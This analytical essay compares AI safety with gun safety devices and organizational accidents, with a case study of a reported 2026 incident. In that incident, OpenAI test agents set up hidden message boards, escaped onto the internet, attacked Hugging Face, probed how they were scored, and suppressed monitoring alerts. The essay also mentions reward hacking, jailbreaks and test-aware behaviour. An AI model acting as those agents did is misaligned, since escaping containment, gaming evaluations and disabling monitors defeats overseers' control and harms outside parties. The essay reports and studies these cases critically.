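| Organizations underestimate risk | *Challenger* space shuttle | Engineers warned that launching in the cold was dangerous, but managers went ahead |
| Incentives push safety aside | Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing cited a new system's record in a military tanker, though the airliner's version had key differences that pilots weren't told about |
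| Constant rush uses up safety margins | USS *Scorpion* | The Navy cut back the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner |
| Staff hide or ignore bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | An internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, which then changed the assumptions in its risk model |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Operators said they had followed procedure, on a reactor whose control rods had been changed without adequate records |
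| Blame falls on the nearest person | Uber's self-driving car | Prosecutors charged the backup driver after the car failed to recognize the person it killed |

Chernobyl also illustrates the danger of rushing. The plant delayed a safety test until late at night because nearby factories needed power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift did not recognize the hazard this created.

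Kroll and colleagues see the same patterns in AI companies. Managers treat a good benchmark score as evidence of safety, safety reviewers can't veto a release, and companies justify short testing by saying they are in a race. When a product fails, the company can blame the human who was supposed to check its output. For example, a nurse may take the blame for missing a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation, even if the hospital gave her no realistic way to catch it.

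These cases show how organizations can turn a known hazard into a disaster, but not how often that happens. Plenty of companies rush their work and discourage bad news without having a major accident, and a list of disasters leaves them out. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The *Scorpion* is a particularly weak example because the Navy's inquiry could not establish why the submarine sank.

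Kroll and colleagues propose modest remedies: organizations should include critics who look for the worst case, keep records that let investigators trace a decision, and rehearse failures before they happen. They admit that an official critic has little effect if colleagues don't take the criticism seriously, and that documentation can become an expensive formality. They object to treating technical work on models as sufficient, though they say they do not dismiss it.

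Kroll and colleagues' best example of a remedy that works is site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. It gives each service an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about nine hours a year. Once the service has used up those hours, the company delays new features until the service is stable again. Managers agree to the limit in advance, when no product launch is at stake, and deliberately make it hard to override later. But a company loses money when its website goes down, so it has its own reason to keep the agreement. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, regulators or other outsiders have to impose the limit.

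### Defenses outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think developers expect too much of the model, and would put the main defenses where attacks arrive. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using the example of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords.

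A criminal planning a phishing attack might have a model collect details from someone's public profile and write a persuasive email. Each request is ordinary, and only the criminal's software contains the plan that connects them. A model that receives only the second request can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. If developers gave the model access to more of the user's personal information, it could judge the user's intent better, but thieves would have more to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on filters that scan incoming email, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff who can recognize phishing. These defenses also work against phishing emails written by people. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening orders for the materials.

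A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* agrees with many of these points but rejects the blanket rule. It argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which takes skill. The phishing example supports Narayanan and Kapoor because a request for an email looks innocent, but a request for help with a biological weapon often doesn't, and Anthropic's classifiers stopped most such attempts in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor called the brittleness of trained refusals inherent and unlikely to be fixable. They are right that experts still get through, but the British tests showed that safeguards can slow them down a lot. Since Narayanan and Kapoor also write "We are not against model alignment", the disagreement is mostly over which defense should come first.

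The defenses Kapoor and Narayanan prefer are also largely technical. An email filter is engineering, and getting every hospital and school to install a good one is the institutional problem. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they call this goal resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue that restricting access to powerful models creates a single chokepoint and gains a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. They say governments should use that time to help power grids, hospitals and small agencies find their own weaknesses.

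They concede that governments have done little of this. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at any of these. Restricting a few companies is much simpler, since the executive branch can act alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put institutions first, because the case against relying on technological fixes depends on deeper change being achievable, and two of its best advocates have explained why that change mostly hasn't happened.

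### What if the model obeys the wrong person?

Some AI researchers go further and hold that no technical advance, even in alignment, is safe in itself. A method for making a model do what its user intends will work for anyone who has the model, whether they want help with medical research or with writing code for a dangerous new AI system. On this view, researchers can't know whether their work will benefit humanity unless they have a realistic idea of who will use it and how.

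Critics of this argument reply that it treats two different failures as one. If a model does exactly what a criminal wants, they say, its developers have succeeded at alignment and something else has gone wrong. This depends on how one defines alignment, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better training might fix a model that ignores its user's intentions, but it could also make a model more useful to a criminal.

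They also object that work on alignment can be worthwhile even if someone will misuse it, as long as it reduces the total risk. Suppose AI with unintended aims poses a 10% chance of catastrophe, and misuse of obedient AI poses a separate 5% chance. A training method that halves the first risk but raises the second to 7% would lower the total from about 15% to about 12%. If it instead raised the second to 12%, the total would rise to about 17%.

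These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that the case for alignment work depends partly on a judgment about society, because laws and institutions affect how much damage an obedient AI system does. A researcher who thinks unintended aims are by far the larger danger can still reasonably work on alignment without settling how well laws and institutions would limit that damage.

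Another objection is that a sufficiently capable AI might work out what people want by studying human values. If it would reach the same answer in any country, it would matter less who built it. But this assumes that there is a single answer to find, and that the AI's builders would let it act on that answer when it conflicted with their instructions.

### Ownership, labor and surveillance

The broadest criticism of AI safety discussions is that they leave out who owns AI, how it affects workers and whom it is used to watch. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that if AI develops as other technologies have, risks such as job losses, worse working conditions, inequality, concentrated power and mass surveillance are far more important than catastrophic misalignment. These harms arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests. The essay describes its concern as "simply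 about the current path of capitalism".

A better-behaved model doesn't help with harms of this kind. If an employer buys an AI system to monitor its staff, improving the system's alignment gives the employer better monitoring. DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their safety plan because they thought a developer could do little about them.

The critics also ask who gets to decide what counts as safe. Kroll and colleagues describe this as a question of jurisdiction and say that technical experts gain authority over social problems they aren't trained to judge. Dobbe complains that the technology industry dominates the European bodies that write AI standards. Other critics say that companies use the threat of an arms race to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI, and that democratic institutions should set those thresholds.

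Critics also dispute the vocabulary. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to describing commercial AI companies as neutral labs, and to calling the Hugging Face agents an "AI civilization", because that phrase draws attention away from the people at OpenAI who failed to contain them. A Lawfare commentary points out that a breach presented as a warning about powerful AI also works as a product demonstration, although it explicitly rejects the idea that OpenAI staged the attack. It borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself.

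A warning can help a company's sales and still be accurate. The dispute over language is a useful caution about blame, but writers can describe the agents' coordination in detail without calling them a civilization.

Changing who owns AI would not remove the danger of accidents either. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, but the government's demand for power and the factories' quotas still created pressure to hurry. The political critique is strongest on surveillance and labor, where a product can do harm while working as its owner intends. It is much less useful when a model does something its owner didn't want.

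The industry's wealth could also weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That gives California a strong reason to be lenient with both companies, though it sued OpenAI.

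### When the defect is in the model

Engineers have a good reply when the danger is a system pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Institutions can delay, contain or ban such a system and fine its developer, but they can't make it safe to use if nobody knows how to train a capable model that stays within its instructions. On this view, the training method is the root cause, and a law that leaves it unchanged treats the symptom.

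AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can control advanced AI well enough without aligning it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. AI Futures Project objects to setting aside a whole category of risks in this way. The asteroid comparison doesn't justify neglecting the risk, since astronomers resolved the uncertainty only because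 they kept measuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organizations extend trust gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it make important decisions. This is a sensible account of how companies adopt most machines, but it assumes that a system has only the access its owners have chosen to give it. OpenAI's agents gained much more access than that while the company was still testing them.

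### What went wrong at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended most of the agents to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and began looking for help on other companies' systems.

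OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve their scores.

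Most of the causes had a technical and an organizational side.

| What went wrong | Technical side | Organizational side |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated | Training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their environment | OpenAI identified the rising trend only when it looked back after the incident |
| Agents wouldn't give up | They tried riskier methods the longer they worked | The test included many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
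| Agents worked together | The habit probably spread from training in which OpenAI had agents cooperate | OpenAI gave supposedly separate agents a shared service that wasn't designed to isolate its users |
| The response came late | A security alert on July 19 led to the discovery, more than a week after the agents had resumed | The leaders who responded to trouble in early July didn't know the significance of what a team had seen in May |

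The unsolved tasks are an example of how the two sides combine. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing the broken tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible, might have prevented much of the trouble. Neither step requires a breakthrough in alignment. But there is also something wrong with a model that attacks other companies when it can't finish a test.

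The strongest evidence for the engineers comes from early July. The agents' activity had knocked out the shared service, so OpenAI's security team closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. By the end of July 8, the agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet. This closely fits the definition of a root cause, because OpenAI blocked the later effects and the underlying tendency produced them again almost at once. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

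The weeks before the breach give the organizational explanation its best support. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, and the staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has conceded that with hindsight "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", a passage that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also quotes. The monitoring worked on June 27, but OpenAI seems to have lacked something like an error budget, an agreement made beforehand that an alert of this kind would stop the test.

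Either a better-behaved model or a more careful company could have prevented the attack, because several conditions had to coincide, as they did in the death of Kenzo Dix. It is more useful to ask which remedy would keep working. Better procedures would have helped immediately and required no new science, but they have to keep working as models become more capable. Better training would improve the agents' behavior wherever they run, but OpenAI can't yet be sure that training has removed a tendency that may appear only in unusual conditions.

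The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents in complex systems can arise even when each part works as designed. The idea fits some of what happened. The shared service let agents install software, as intended, and the models were good at finding flaws, which was the skill OpenAI was testing. But parts of the system also failed, since the agents exploited defects in other software and some continued after writing that the attack was probably unauthorized.

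Hugging Face's experience partly supports the case for defenses outside the model. Its security didn't keep OpenAI's agents out, but the company publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to those agents. OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this shutdown, but it came after the agents had run their own code on dozens of another company's servers.

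The published record reveals more about the agents' reasoning than about the staff's. METR's team had access to more than a thousand transcripts of agents' reasoning, though it relied on often-unreliable AI tools to analyze them and OpenAI could redact confidential information. OpenAI's investigation process and its plans for fixing the problem were outside METR's scope, so its report contains little about management. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own technical report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. As a result, outsiders can't tell why staff let the evaluation continue in June.

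About a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and well before its own report came out, METR had called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine the "motives" behind an agent's misbehavior and how training and deployment had produced them. They would thus trace the causes further back than the security flaws, though a critic like Olson would want them to continue to the commercial decisions that shaped the training.

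### What a lawsuit can change

California's complaint is about those decisions. The Los Angeles Times reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and the result of a culture that prioritized growth and rapid development. The warnings in May and June make it plausible that the attack was foreseeable. The claim about culture is harder to establish, because a bad decision about an alert could come from confusion or misjudgment as well as from commercial pressure. Internal messages might show which it was. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on it.

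OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have said that their own models hacked real systems during testing. If careful and careless companies alike have this problem, the likely cause is the training methods they share, but the pattern is equally consistent with Bonta's explanation because they also share investors' expectations and the fear of falling behind. A company that used the same methods under much less pressure would make a better comparison, but there isn't an obvious one among the leading developers.

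IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state's demands include court orders, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, and surrendering profits could cost far more.

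A court order could have more effect than the penalties. A judge could require OpenAI to stop a test whenever agents reach the internet without permission, and to have someone outside the project decide when it may resume. But the judge couldn't order OpenAI to use a training method that nobody has invented. Even an order to monitor agents closely would depend on engineering, because OpenAI found that some of its agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the complaint.

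## How far does the comparison between guns and AI hold?

A court could order a pistol maker to fit a magazine disconnect, but no comparable part reliably keeps an AI agent within its instructions. Experience with guns can still inform AI safeguards, but only where the two products work alike. Most writers who compare them, however, have done so to argue about who should be allowed to have AI.

### Who compares AI with guns

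AI is more commonly compared to nuclear weapons than to guns. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk, while the European Union's AI Act borrows from product safety law. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, includes "product" and "weapon". Its examples of weapons are killer robots and weapons of mass destruction, and ordinary firearms do not appear.

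*AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a 2023 article by Dean, compared AI to guns rather than nuclear weapons. Dean argued that nuclear weapons are safest in a few rational hands, whereas guns are safest when many people have them, because an armed citizen can stop an armed criminal. Dean thought intelligence was like guns in this respect, since people without AI would be at the mercy of the companies that have it, just as a defendant without a lawyer is at a prosecutor's mercy. Dean therefore opposed regulation and wanted more nonprofit funding for models that anyone can run.

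Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* makes a more practical argument against a campaign to ban superintelligence and license advanced AI development. It grants that a ban might work for a short time, since a large data center is about as hard to hide as an illegal gun factory. But people can now print guns at home, and the article expects that cheaper computing will eventually let them do the same with advanced AI. It still recommends prohibiting AI from controlling power plants, dams and, in most situations, weapons. Somebody would have to enforce those prohibitions, so the article objects to particular kinds of regulation more than to regulation in general.

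A third gun-rights piece, Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, welcomes the idea that AI is dangerous. It argues that the Second Amendment suits AI better than the First because the Second is based on the idea that many people should have dangerous technology. It calls all the risks of AI "ultimately technological problems", which shows more faith in technological fixes than Alvin Weinberg had.

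The other side also uses the comparison. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian think tank ASPI responds to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had defended wide access to AI as a balance of power. Wroe likens this to giving 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good people outshoot the bad. He points out that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats.

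Gun statistics can't settle this dispute. Wide access is safer only if defenders gain as much from the technology as attackers do, and that depends on the kind of attack. A hospital can use a model to find and repair a flaw in its software before anyone exploits it, and no gun offers that kind of protection. But a defender facing a new biological virus would still have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, even with the same model as the attacker.

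### Safeguards with gaps

How each product works matters more than who owns it in judging safety devices. Hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, differ from open-weight models on nearly every relevant point.

| | Gun | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker change it after release? | No, unless the owner sends it back | Yes, for every user at once | No |
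| Can the maker see how people use it? | No | Yes | No |
| Can users remove the safeguard? | Often, with tools | They can sometimes evade it | Yes, with further training |
| What does another copy cost? | The price of a gun, or of printing one | Users can't make one | Almost nothing |
| Can it pursue an aim nobody gave it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison works well for gaps in coverage, because in both cases someone planning harm can choose an unprotected product. Someone who cannot fire a personalized pistol can take the ordinary one in the same closet, and someone blocked by a classifier on a leading chatbot can use an open-weight model that reaches the same ability a few months later.

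The comparison also holds for users who are determined to defeat the device. A hacker opened the lock on the Armatix pistol with magnets. People can retrain an open-weight model, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that they can also jailbreak it by wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. The problem is larger for AI, because one skilled person can strip the safeguards from a model and post the altered copy for everyone else, while each owner of an Armatix pistol would have to use magnets on their own gun.

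A personalized gun fires for its owner whatever the owner intends, and a chatbot's age check admits any adult, so neither stops an authorized user who means harm. Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, reports that the man who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before the attack, and asked how many deaths a school shooting would need to get national press coverage. Unlike a gun, a chatbot receives words that can indicate what its user intends. A classifier could have flagged his question, though a journalism student might ask the same thing.

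### What the maker can do after the sale

A gun can stay in use for decades after its maker has lost control of it. By GAO's figures, a device fitted to every new gun would be on only 17% of guns after ten years. By contrast, a company that hosts its AI model can improve it for every user overnight.

ChatGPT's answers to people talking about suicide changed almost that quickly. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated from OpenAI's published figures that the default model responded acceptably in about 40% of such conversations until July 2025, about 80% in August and September, and 92% from October to December. Users didn't have to buy or install anything. The figures rest on OpenAI's own test, so they are better evidence of how fast a company can change its product than of how the product behaves in ordinary use.

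An AI company can also cut off a single customer. According to The Truth About Guns' *OpenAI Shuts Down AI Gun Turret Developer*, OpenAI ended the access of a developer who had built a device that used ChatGPT to aim and fire a rifle on spoken commands, a power the rifle's manufacturer did not have. Governments can use this control too, well or badly, whereas they could not take a popular pistol from every home and return it a few weeks later. Open Source Defense complains that the public lost open access to Anthropic's Fable model for 20 days in 2026, and fears that such interference will become normal.

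One argument for the 2005 limit on suits against gun makers is that a company shouldn't pay for a criminal's misuse of its product. This argument is weaker for AI companies, which continue to control their products after release. A gun maker doesn't know who is holding the gun or why, but according to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI had flagged hundreds of their son's messages before he died.

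AI companies have nonetheless sought similar protection. Futurism's *Not Our Problem* reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield companies from liability when AI causes "critical harms", such as mass deaths, injuries to more than 100 people or over $1 billion in property damage. A proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, would instead let people sue developers over defective designs, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

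An open-weight model is much more like a gun, because its developer can't recall it. It is even harder to contain than a gun because it can be copied. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) warns that 3D printing is becoming cheaper and more accessible, which narrows this difference, but each printed gun still takes material and work. A large model is cheap to copy but expensive to run, because it needs powerful hardware. A reader replied to Shooting News Weekly that this is a weak barrier, because anyone with a credit card can rent computing power from a cloud company by the second.

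A downloaded model may become less dangerous with age, whereas an old revolver can kill as easily as a new one. The model becomes less useful for breaking into computers once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, but this doesn't apply to its knowledge of dangerous biological viruses.

### A gun has no aims

The comparison fails when the product itself acts. A pistol can go off when someone drops it, but a part that blocks the firing pin can prevent this, and the pistol can't work around it. After OpenAI closed its agents' route to the internet, the agents looked for another way and found one. With guns, the return rate depends on whether a person turns to another means. An AI agent can switch to another means itself, even when everyone involved wants it to stop.

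No gun device corresponds to alignment, because a gun has no goals for an engineer to correct. Locks and indicators affect who can fire a gun and what that person knows. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) comes closest to proposing a counterpart. It argues that guns "have no ethical compass" and recommends that ethically correct AI guard them. But such a gun would be only as safe as the AI's judgment, so the AI itself would have to be aligned. AI can get even much simpler judgments wrong. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student.

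Some opponents of AI regulation make much the same argument as the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people", without mentioning guns. In *It Is Impossible to Human-Proof AI Models*, McGarry (2024) accepts basic safeguards but writes that "AI is not the problem" and blames human desires for objectionable content. The investment firm a16z describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". That description fits a criminal using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, but it doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI ordered. Dean's argument has the same gap, since an armed citizen provides protection only if the weapon does what the citizen wants.

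### Why testing the finished product isn't enough

Pistols suit a familiar kind of regulation in which a company builds a product, someone tests it, and it either goes on sale or goes back for more work. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) gives two reasons why this approach is unreliable for advanced AI.

Testing a finished AI system doesn't reliably show how it will behave later. In one of Korzekwa's examples, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In another, a researcher wanted to keep simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and eliminated the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test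 and stopped reproducing during it. A pistol can't adapt to a test, so a laboratory test of its trigger is good evidence of how the trigger will work when the pistol is kept in a nightstand.

Korzekwa's other reason is that AI can do serious harm before its release. A faulty brake poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road, but an AI system under development might escape its test environment, possibly without its developers noticing. The Hugging Face attack, three years after the essay, began this way, during a stage that product safety rules treat as safe.

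Korzekwa is more cautious in the essay than its title suggests, allowing that product safety rules may be useful in combination with others, especially early on, and offering no alternative. Such rules suit many of the harms that chatbots do now. For example, a chatbot's bad answer to a suicidal teenager comes after release, testers can reproduce some of the conditions that lead to it, and the company can correct the product. The rules are least adequate for a system that behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested.

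### Can anyone calculate a preventable share for AI?

American officials certify gun deaths and sort them by intent, which makes it possible to estimate that devices could have prevented about 376 of the 44,447 deaths in 2024. For AI, the main public sources are three collections of incidents that rely heavily on news reports: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), and the AIAAIC repository.

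AI incident reporting systems don't all count the same things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the EU's legal definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. Gun statistics have no comparable category. The AI Incident Database also hosts several systems for classifying incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

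Which incidents get into the database depends partly on chance. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach it, almost all from reports in English. A single prolific contributor often supplies many of the reports on an incident, and one such contributor described stopping when there was nothing new to learn or no time left. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that a database of single events will tend to miss harms that accumulate, which would include a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that large companies are overrepresented.

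Even a rising count is hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it combines three things:

recorded incidents = share of harms reported × amount of use × harm per use

If the number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may be paying more attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, says that underreporting is probably the largest distortion in the database and is probably growing as AI becomes routine.

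To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbots encouraged these acts or failed to discourage them.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
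| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The failure rate per conversation fell, but the number of conversations that went wrong still rose by two-thirds. The totals are probably much too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test and the calculation applies them to every chatbot. A bad response is also very different from a death. When the researchers searched the OECD's collection and removed duplicates and general news stories, they found one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. They treat such counts as a lower bound.

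The closest AI counterpart to the reviews of gun deaths is a study of incidents involving children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,331 reported incidents by the failure most directly involved. They attributed 779 (59%) to how people deployed or governed the system, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's own behavior and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data.

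The study's 15% figure does not measure how many of these incidents better models could prevent. GAO's staff asked whether a particular device would have stopped each death, while Jiao and colleagues asked which failure came closest to the harm. In one of their cases, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The researchers classed this as malicious use, yet an app that refused to make such images would have prevented it. Parental controls on the girls' accounts would not have helped, because the girls never used the app. The coders agreed only moderately about the type of failure, and Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional.

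Researchers could apply GAO's question to each case in the same files by asking whether an age check or a classifier would have prevented the harm. This would give the preventable share of incidents that reached the news, but not a national estimate, because there is no national total of incidents.

Hosted models could eventually yield better evidence than guns ever have. There is no record of whether the boy who shot Kenzo Dix looked at the red dot on the pistol. A company that hosts a model can record the whole conversation, including whether a safeguard responded and what the user did next. Outsiders have seen such records mostly through lawsuits and the few investigations that companies have allowed.

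## Does a working safety device make deeper reform less likely?

A magazine disconnect could save as many lives as its designers hoped and still do harm overall if the legislators who required it then lost interest in storage laws. This is displacement of reform, premise 4 in the critics' argument. Whether a device displaces reform is a separate question from whether it works, because even a useless device could do so if people believed it worked.

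The more lives a deeper reform would save, the less displacement it takes to cancel a device's benefit. Suppose a device saves *D* lives a year, a deeper reform would save *L*, and the device lowers the chance of that reform by Δ. The lower chance of reform means Δ × *L* more deaths a year on average, so the device is worth having if Δ is below *D*/*L*. For gun safety devices, *D* is about 376. Having child-access laws in every state rather than in none might save about 2,700 lives a year, so the devices would do more good than harm unless they cut the chance of such laws by more than 14 percentage points. The true threshold is probably higher because 35 states already have such a law, although the laws and the devices would prevent some of the same deaths.

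For a reform that halved American gun deaths, the threshold would be only 1.7 percentage points. But if such a reform had a 1% chance of passing, a device could lower that chance by at most one point, which is too little to cancel the lives it saved.

### The shifting-the-burden loop

The usual account of how displacement happens comes from system dynamics, the study of how feedback makes problems grow or settle. isee systems' *Shifting the Burden* (2010), a software company's blog post, traces the account to Peter Senge's 1990 management book *The Fifth Discipline*. People can relieve a symptom quickly or work on its cause, which is usually slower and harder. Either response reduces the symptom and the pressure to do more, but the quick one does so first, and its side effects can make the slower one harder to carry out. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* compares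 this to Helen Keller, a blind and deaf child whose parents helped her so quickly that she had little need to learn to manage by herself.

Suppose a state legislature is worried about children who shoot each other by accident:

1. Several children die after finding pistols in nightstands, and parents demand action.
2. The legislature could require a fingerprint lock on every new pistol, or make owners lock up all their guns. A storage law would take years to change people's habits, so legislators choose the fingerprint lock.
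3. Deaths fall and the news coverage stops.
4. Parents stop writing to their representatives, and the storage bill dies in committee.
5. More families buy pistols because the lock reassures them, as gun-control critics of smart guns feared, and some keep an old revolver in the same nightstand.
6. Deaths rise again. By now the state has experts on locks and nobody working on storage, so the obvious response is a better lock.

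The process then repeats from step 2, with more guns in more homes than before.

The loop is a hypothesis, and each step could fail. In step 3, the device works as intended. Step 4 is displacement. Step 5 is a further assumption, because relieving a symptom doesn't by itself make the cause worse. Unemployment rose in Britain while gas suicides fell, but no one attributes that rise to the safer gas.

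Step 4 could also have the opposite effect. Alvin Weinberg thought a neat solution draws attention to the problem. A long fight over locks might likewise make storage a familiar issue. California required indicators and disconnects on new pistols and later passed several more gun laws. This is weak evidence against displacement, though, since a state that passes one gun law probably has voters who want others.

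Applying the loop also requires assuming that someone has correctly identified the cause. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden Revisited* warns that people look for "the root cause" as if digging deep enough would reveal one, even though each search uncovers new problems.

### A small energy measure and a carbon tax

The best direct evidence of displacement comes from climate policy. A "nudge" is a small change in how people meet a choice, such as enrolling them in a plan unless they opt out. In 2017 Richard Thaler, the economist who helped make nudges popular, doubted that anyone saw them as a replacement for stronger policies. He noted that the only reference given for this view was a newspaper opinion piece by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho then decided to test whether nudges displace stronger policies, as they recount in *The Hidden Cost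 of Nudging*.

In six experiments published in 2019, participants imagined that they were policymakers. One policy was a carbon tax, set at $40 a ton in the early experiments. The other was a nudge that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Some participants could adopt only the tax, while others could adopt either policy, both or neither. In later versions everyone considered both policies, but the order varied.

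| Version of the experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone or first | Support for the tax with the nudge or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with a new sample | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as more costly | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, with a nudge about pensions instead | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| One policy after the other | 409 | 61% | 43% |
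| Graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| One policy after the other, later sample | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Three of the drops, those of 8 to 10 percentage points, were each small enough to be due to chance, but the combined result of the climate experiments was not. The nudge reduced support for the tax only when both dealt with the same problem, so the pension version rules out the simpler explanation that people dislike adopting two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. More than half of the policy graduates had influenced public policy in their jobs, so experience did not prevent the effect.

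The last experiment suggests a remedy. When the researchers told participants that the nudge would make only a small difference to total emissions, support for the tax returned to 72%, compared with 60% among people who saw the nudge first without that information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Advocates of personalized guns could likewise say that, apart from suicides and killings with stolen guns, the devices would prevent under 1% of gun deaths.

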